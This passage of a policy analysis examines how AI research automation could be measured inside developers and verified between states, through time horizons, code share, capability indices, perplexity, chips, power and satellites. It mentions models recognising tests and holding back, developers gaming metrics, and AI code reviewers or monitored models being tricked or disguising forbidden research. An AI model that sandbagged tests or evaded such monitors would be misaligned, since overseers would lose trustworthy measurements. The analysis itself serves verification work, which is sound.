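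*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes the opposite case with a thought experiment about a company that has the same total computing power as a present developer, but far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge, very fast automated workforce to make much more. The comparison helps expose inconsistent intuitions, but the gains need not match the losses. A company may need its first few researchers to choose good experiments, but have no experiments left for the millionth to run.

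Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily companies can replace computing power with labour. If the elasticity is above 1, a large enough workforce can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve little without more chips.

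They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computing power, so labour seemed to be a good substitute for it, but an elasticity of about zero when they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during the period, but models grew so quickly that each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

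Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle which estimate is right, because they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The difference matters because, if the lower estimate is right, an explosion from software alone would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

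In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that a company with plenty of chips may still be unable to use a vast automated workforce, because some experiments depend on earlier results and the AI researchers have to coordinate their plans and combine their findings. An explosion could still occur if methods for dividing up research improve fast enough. Otherwise, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

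The debate also affects how to interpret Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. When he includes the growth in computing power, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

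Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed supply of chips, 100 times as much labour makes progress about 13 times as fast. The fourfold productivity gain considered in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) would make it about 2.1 times as fast. With four times the computing power as well, progress would be four times as fast. Regulators could therefore slow research by limiting its computing power, without having to establish how much of the work AI did.

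### Too early, too late, or dependent on intent

ControlAI's rule applies too early. It would stop AI coding assistance while people were still making the important decisions, and it treats a network that grades answers much like a fleet of AI systems that runs its own research programme. The Beijing line would also apply too early if regulators read "able to" literally.

MIRI's restrictions also take effect early, but for a different reason. Efficiency gains accumulate, and a published method can't be made secret again, so a regulator who waited for a dangerous gain would also have to deal with all the earlier ones. This justifies an early restriction if the goal is to prevent superintelligence altogether, but not if it is only to keep people in charge of research.

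A trigger set at full automation fires too late. A company can get most of the speedup from automation while people still do a small share of the work, and in Tadepalli's model an intelligence explosion can happen without full automation. The delay would matter less if computing power were severely limited, because even a fully automated company might then become only a few times faster.

A speed limit based on measurements triggers late, and one based on forecasts may trigger early. A speed limit can also trigger for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a delivery of new chips.

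The approval rule depends most on intent. Two companies could run identical fleets on the same experiments, and only one would be acting legally, because its manager meant to authorise months of independent research while the other's had approved only a short test. A requirement for human assistance would depend less on intent, since inspectors could look for work that people had done. Some of the other rules also require judgements about purpose, including Anthropic's 14-day wait and, when a safety method raises capability, MIRI's treaty. Full automation and the rate of progress depend much less on intent, but an outsider would need detailed internal company records to establish either.

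## Measuring research automation inside a developer

Inspectors with full access to a developer could test its most capable internal models, read the records of how staff use them, and measure how much each generation improves on the last. Developers already publish some of these figures, mostly to show how quickly they are progressing. If a high figure could halt their research, they would have a reason to make it look low, so the same measures may be less reliable under a treaty.

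### Time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task by how long people took. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could then measure.

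A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can stand in for a researcher for 12 hours. At 80% reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes. Automatic scoring also overstates the models' abilities. METR researchers reported in the group's *Notes* in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

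*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate, because measuring how long a human takes means paying an expert for weeks of work on a single test.

A developer that wanted a short measured horizon could give evaluators an older version of the model, limit the computing power it may use on each task, or train it to do badly. With full access, inspectors could choose the version and set the computing limit themselves. Even then, a model could recognise a test and hold back. Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake.

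### Research tasks that agents finish alone

A developer can also measure how often its agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

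In its September report, OpenAI explained how it makes such estimates. An AI classifier reads each session's records, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It also found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a success rate that ignores human help would greatly overstate how much agents do alone.

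Anthropic reports that its coding agent's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

These rates depend on which tasks people delegate. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If routine tasks make up 22% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 60%, the rate doubles to 46%. OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved in the other direction, since the company says they increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. If so, the real improvement may be larger than the measured one. But a developer that wanted a low rate could easily get one by giving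 its agents many tasks they can't do.

Inspectors could prevent this by choosing a sample of past research tasks and giving the same one to every new model. They would have to keep the sample out of the training data and replace it when it became too easy. They should also have people check some of the AI classifier's verdicts, because a small change in its instructions could move the rate by several points.

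### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes is one of the easiest figures to obtain. Anthropic counts the lines added to its main codebase and traces which ones Claude wrote. Claude's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

This share is already so high that it can hardly serve as a trigger. It could rise from 80% to 100% while people still made every important decision. The amount of code may be a better indicator, since Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

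METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how much the eightfold increase in code might raise research output overall. On a standard economic assumption, if coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, multiplying code output by 8 multiplies their total output by 8^*β*. With *β* at one half, researchers produce 2.8 times as much, and with *β* at one third, twice as much. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If half of the new code were padding, the output of useful code would have risen only fourfold, and the first estimate would fall from 2.8 to 2.

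A developer could change these numbers without lying. AI tends to write as much code as its instructions allow, so the developer could ask for shorter programs. It could also have engineers retype or lightly edit the AI's code, which would make the record of who wrote it less reliable.

Usage is harder to disguise, because it appears on the computing bill. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, which rose to $2,400 by October. These figures measure how much the company relies on agents but not what it gets from them, since an agent running a failed experiment can add as much to the bill as one that makes a discovery.

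### Fixed optimisation tests

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

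The test is valuable because the task stays the same, so an improvement can't come from easier work or more generous graders. But the 52-fold figure depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and frontier developers have already removed much of the waste from theirs, so it does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. The test also covers only the middle of the research process, since people choose the goal and the measure of success.

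An old test can leak into training data, which would raise a model's score without any gain in research ability. A developer subject to a trigger would be tempted to lower the score, and could do so by choosing starting code that was already nearly optimal, leaving the model little to improve. Inspectors could guard against both by writing several new problems each year and having each model attempt the old and new ones together.

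Public contests provide a check that does not depend on one company. METR has studied the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and classified the improvements by whether they came from people or AI agents. Such contests would miss any discovery that a developer kept to itself.

### Staff estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

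The restriction to projects they would have done anyway is important because AI makes some work so easy that people do it for the first time, such as clearing a long list of minor faults. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. This adds a lot to the volume of work, but the company had put the fixes off for years and might never have assigned anyone to make them. Counting them as four years of progress overstates their effect on the next model.

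In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) argued that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. Staff would also have a reason to answer low if they knew that a high answer could stop their project.

Records of actual sessions may be more reliable. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by METR's technical staff to see whether such transcripts could provide an upper limit on the time saved by AI. A developer could let inspectors analyse its own transcripts in the same way, although the transcripts would also reveal its research.

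### Research judgement

Anthropic tested whether AI can decide what to try in research, the question that remains if AI takes over the coding and the experiments. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

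Anthropic chose 129 moments when the person had done badly. Judges preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 to the person's own next move 51% of the time, and they preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of more than eight points either way. On another 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, judges preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

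The test is better at measuring improvement between models than at measuring whether any of them has good judgement. Its judge may also favour the same choices as the model it is grading, since both are versions of Claude. The test also measures how well a model chooses the next step in somebody else's project, which is much easier than deciding which project is worth a year's work.

METR's November tests tried to measure something closer to that kind of decision. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that autumn 2026 models still lacked some of the judgement that fully automated research would need. But a treaty could not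 easily use such tests, because a government could always dispute the graders' taste.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A speed limit needs a measure of how fast AI models improve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI's capability, so Epoch AI can compare AIs that never took the same tests.

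In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, five more than the previous best. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon after. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The points are a little like IQ points. A higher score means a more capable model, but nobody can show that the step from 160 to 170 is as large as the one from 110 to 120. It is therefore risky to say that progress has doubled, because a different statistical model could stretch the top of the scale and turn a linear trend into an accelerating one.

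Comparing several capability measures can show where progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures, including the ECI, accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on the fourth, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not accelerate. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. Capabilities may therefore have accelerated mainly where developers were trying to improve them.

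A company can raise its ECI by training for the benchmarks. It could also keep the score down by withholding its best models from public testing. An inspector would need to score internal models too, as METR did at Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though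 Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

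The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

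The cause of the speed-up is even less certain than its size. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning for reasoning at scale, and Anthropic did so later. METR thought that most of the current acceleration came from AI, but also said that other factors had probably influenced the late-2025 speed-up.

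Future data should help distinguish these explanations. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a single boost, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate should rise again as the models improve, unless something such as a chip shortage prevents it.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even a government that trusted METR completely would learn only METR's conclusions from the report, and other informed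 people might interpret the same evidence differently.

### Perplexity

To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model on a text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the recorded probabilities.

| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
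|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2.5 |

Model A's probabilities multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Model B is better, with a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for model A and 0.92 for model B.

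In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

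AI's help with research is one possible cause, but gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the ideas it had accumulated and then quickly use the larger supply of chips it had built up. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that backlog.

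The ECI did not show a comparable break for OpenAI. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Capability tests let a model write out long reasoning before it answers, while a perplexity test scores each prediction as it comes. A model might therefore be much better at predicting text but gain less than expected from a long chain of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports.

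### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jakub Pachocki published the data as part of his case for using perplexity in shared safety standards. He accepts that publishing it shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for common measures outweighs this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity has advantages over a cap on computing power, since it falls when developers find better algorithms as well as when they use more chips. It has also remained useful while one benchmark after another became too easy for models.

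Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

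The first objection is that developers measure loss on the raw model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would not have captured this difference, which equals about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

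A developer that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. This could also make them harder to control, because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. While it waited for the limit to loosen, the developer could also find better ways to train, and its next model might then be a large jump in capability over the last.

A company could game the number by stopping pretraining just above the permitted loss, measuring the model, and then continuing to train on similar text and calling that a later stage. It could also leave out of pretraining the kind of text that the test contains. The choice of text is a problem even for honest companies, since a model that has learned from OpenAI's other code has an advantage when tested on a sample of OpenAI's code. A shared limit would need a secret sample that no company had written,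 and a rule for comparing models that divide text into tokens of different lengths.

A change in pace also makes it hard to predict when a developer will reach such a limit. If a treaty set the limit 0.1 below the present loss, OpenAI would have taken four and a half years to reach it at its old pace, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

### From a figure to a line

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set one threshold for automated research based on what AI can do and another based on how fast research moves. The table uses the wording of Anthropic's 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

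| Company | Threshold for speed | Normal pace for comparison | Threshold for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, with AI plausibly responsible | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Replace all research staff at a cost within a factor of five |
| OpenAI | Five times as fast for several months | 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster, for example twice | 2020 to 2024 | Automate any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

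OpenAI's thresholds in the table are for its "critical" level. It also had an earlier "high" level, at which a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

A company could cross one of these thresholds and be far from another. If its research had sped up 1.9 times, as METR's benchmark estimate suggests for Anthropic, it would be close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's factor of five. The choice of normal pace matters as much as the multiple. OpenAI's ECI scores were already rising about twice as fast in 2025 as before reasoning models, so on that index its progress would have come close to Google DeepMind's example without much help from AI agents. Whether it counted would then depend on the definition's requirement that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic's policy has a similar requirement, which Cotra reads as excluding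 speed-ups from more computing power.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that rounding can affect whether AI appears to have doubled the speed of research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

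The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but under a treaty it could decide whether thousands of people had to stop work. Drafters would need to specify in advance how to treat uncertainty. METR's benchmark estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which would have triggered a rule that applied whenever the interval included 2, but not one that required the whole interval to lie above 2. The first rule would cause more false alarms, while the second would give companies a reason to keep poor records, because worse data make the interval wider.

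### How far away is a working month?

Suppose a treaty set its threshold at a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A model with a horizon of *h* hours is log₂(167/*h*) doublings away from that threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which leaves 3.8 doublings. These would take about 15 months if horizons double every four months, or 27 months if they double every seven.

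Mythos Preview provides a newer starting point of at least 16 hours, from April 2026. The last row of the table starts from Opus 4.6 again but requires 80% reliability.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date if doubling every 4 months | Date if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% reliability, February 2026 | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 16 hours at 50% reliability, April 2026 | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
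| 70 minutes at 80% reliability, February 2026 | 7.2 | June 2028 | April 2030 |

Updating the starting point hardly changes the dates. Requiring 80% reliability delays the crossing by more than a year at the faster pace and by about two years at the slower one. Negotiators who agreed on "one working month" without specifying a success rate would leave most of the decision undecided.

The lower rate is safer if results are easy to check, because the developer can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that worked. Four independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate give a 94% chance of at least one success. The higher rate makes more sense for research whose errors are hard to spot, since a mistake in the first week could spoil the rest of the month.

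## What one state can detect of another's automated research

A foreign government usually can't test a developer's internal models or read its research records, so it has to begin with the physical traces: chips, electricity, buildings, people and code. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what goes on inside them, and a lot of AI research doesn't need one.

### Buildings and power

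Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, and almost all of that power becomes heat that the operator must remove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses cooling equipment to estimate how small a data centre must be to look like an ordinary building. A site with 10,000 chips needs an array of tall cooling towers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings of that size have even one cooling tower, so the combination stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and needs no conspicuous cooling.

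Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but are much less reliable below that. This threshold comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

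Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for an agency to examine one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips.

Satellite images can also help check companies' claims about announced sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with the companies' announcements and finds inconsistencies. But Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computing power under agreements that are sometimes secret, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for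 Hidden Datacenters*.

### Counting chips

A state could also track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. The supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could account for most new chips.

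The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

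The draft agreement would bring existing clusters under monitoring in order of size, largest first. Each group's deadline roughly matches the time its smallest cluster, running at full speed, would need to reach the agreement's training cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of cluster | Deadline for monitoring | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
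| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

This schedule suits a cap on training, but research experiments can be much smaller than training runs. Even at half speed, a cluster of 100 chips could complete more than 400 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each before its deadline on day 100.

### How much computing power a discovery takes

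*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the size of experiments. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing power used for every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the hardware. Scher's figure that about half of the innovations needed less than eight H100s is based on this catalogue. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips much older than the H100.

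A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to test, because they only made the same mathematics run faster. Some still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed experiments and, often, later work to confirm that an idea holds in larger models. The sample also excludes all training after pretraining and the private discoveries of companies such as OpenAI. The research therefore probably took more computing power than the totals suggest. But researchers who were short of chips would have used them more carefully, so some might have succeeded with less.

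The hardware used to develop each innovation also roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett thinks capping hardware at that level might slow progress.

There is also good evidence that small experiments aren't enough to show which ideas will work at scale. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher cites a 2025 interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google discussed the many ideas that do well in small tests but scale poorly. He also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A secret project could develop ideas on a few chips, which no known method would reliably find, but it would be easiest to catch when it used the much larger cluster needed to learn which ideas improve a frontier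 model.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to verify a ban on AI research such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
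| Declared chips | 5 | Monitoring of prompts and outputs, review of training code and data |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Limits on training models that can do AI research, protection of weights against theft |

Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the traditional sense. In one, national leaders publicly condemn secret projects so that subordinates know they should refuse to take part. Most of the second and third groups need the cooperation of the inspected state and work only on organisations and chips that inspectors already know about.

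Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family. Intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and monitor the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance frontier AI. They would have less physical evidence to look for than when they search for nuclear weapons, because chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint.

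A suspicion would then have to lead to an inspection. The short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are an obvious model, since the suspected state may not refuse one. But no member has ever demanded one, so it is hard to know how well similar inspections for AI would work between rival states.

**Automated code review.** An AI would read a declared developer's research code, experiment logs and documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. The inspectors would not see the rest, which would protect trade secrets. They would need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They would also need to trust it not to miss violations or deliberately let them through.

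**Monitoring inference.** Software could check the prompts, tool use and outputs of every model on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already run similar checks for other misuse, so Scher thinks adding AI research to them would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the checks cover every chip would be much harder. Users or models might also disguise the research, and inference takes so few chips that even a small unmonitored cluster could matter.

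Inspectors could look for signs of secret research by checking the code for every large training run for methods that nobody had published or declared before the ban. A secret project might discover a better algorithm on a small cluster, but to train a large model with it, the project may have to use a cluster that inspectors know about, because the largest clusters are the easiest to monitor. Reviewing the code wouldn't prevent the discovery or the algorithm's use on secret chips, but it would make the algorithm harder to use at scale.

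To limit models that can do AI research, Scher suggests, as an illustration, capping computer code at 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would need a reliable way to confirm which data went into the model, and methods for this are still experimental. A percentage cap also doesn't limit the total amount of code. It would allow 500 billion tokens of code in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, and a developer could double that by doubling the dataset.

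A more basic weakness of the test is that nobody can currently establish the most a model can do. Neither limit affects existing models, so governments would also have to stop the spread of their weights. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a determined state.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could combine several methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, and proposes six layers of verification.

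| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with declared work | Both sides could add some versions to existing chips, but the analysis needs more research |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Needs new sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
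| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence from informants, communications and computer networks | Ready, but other states can't easily check the findings |

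Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the first three until the technology improves. Their plan also covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That suits a rule on large training runs, but much of the research in Barnett's catalogue would be too small for the plan to cover.

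Power metering can show that a data centre did no large training run, but it can't rule out many small experiments. The owner declares what its chips did, and inspectors use the meter readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. Suppose that 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm how 95% of that time was used. In the remaining 360,000 chip-hours, the chips could perform about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at half their peak speed. That is too little for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so the owner has shown that it kept to MIRI's cap that month, though it could still have run about 650 research experiments of 10^21 FLOP each.

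Power readings might also help inspectors identify the kind of work a chip is doing, because training and inference put different demands on it. Scher and Thiergart expect the two to be difficult to tell apart from power use alone if a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Even if power readings could separate training from inference perfectly, they would not distinguish an agent designing a training algorithm from one designing a shopping website, since both are inference.

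One of the more practical ideas in their report has the same gap. Inspectors could restrict how much data passes between groups of chips, leaving enough for a model to answer questions but too little for the groups to train a large model together. Automated researchers could still read, think and write code under this limit.

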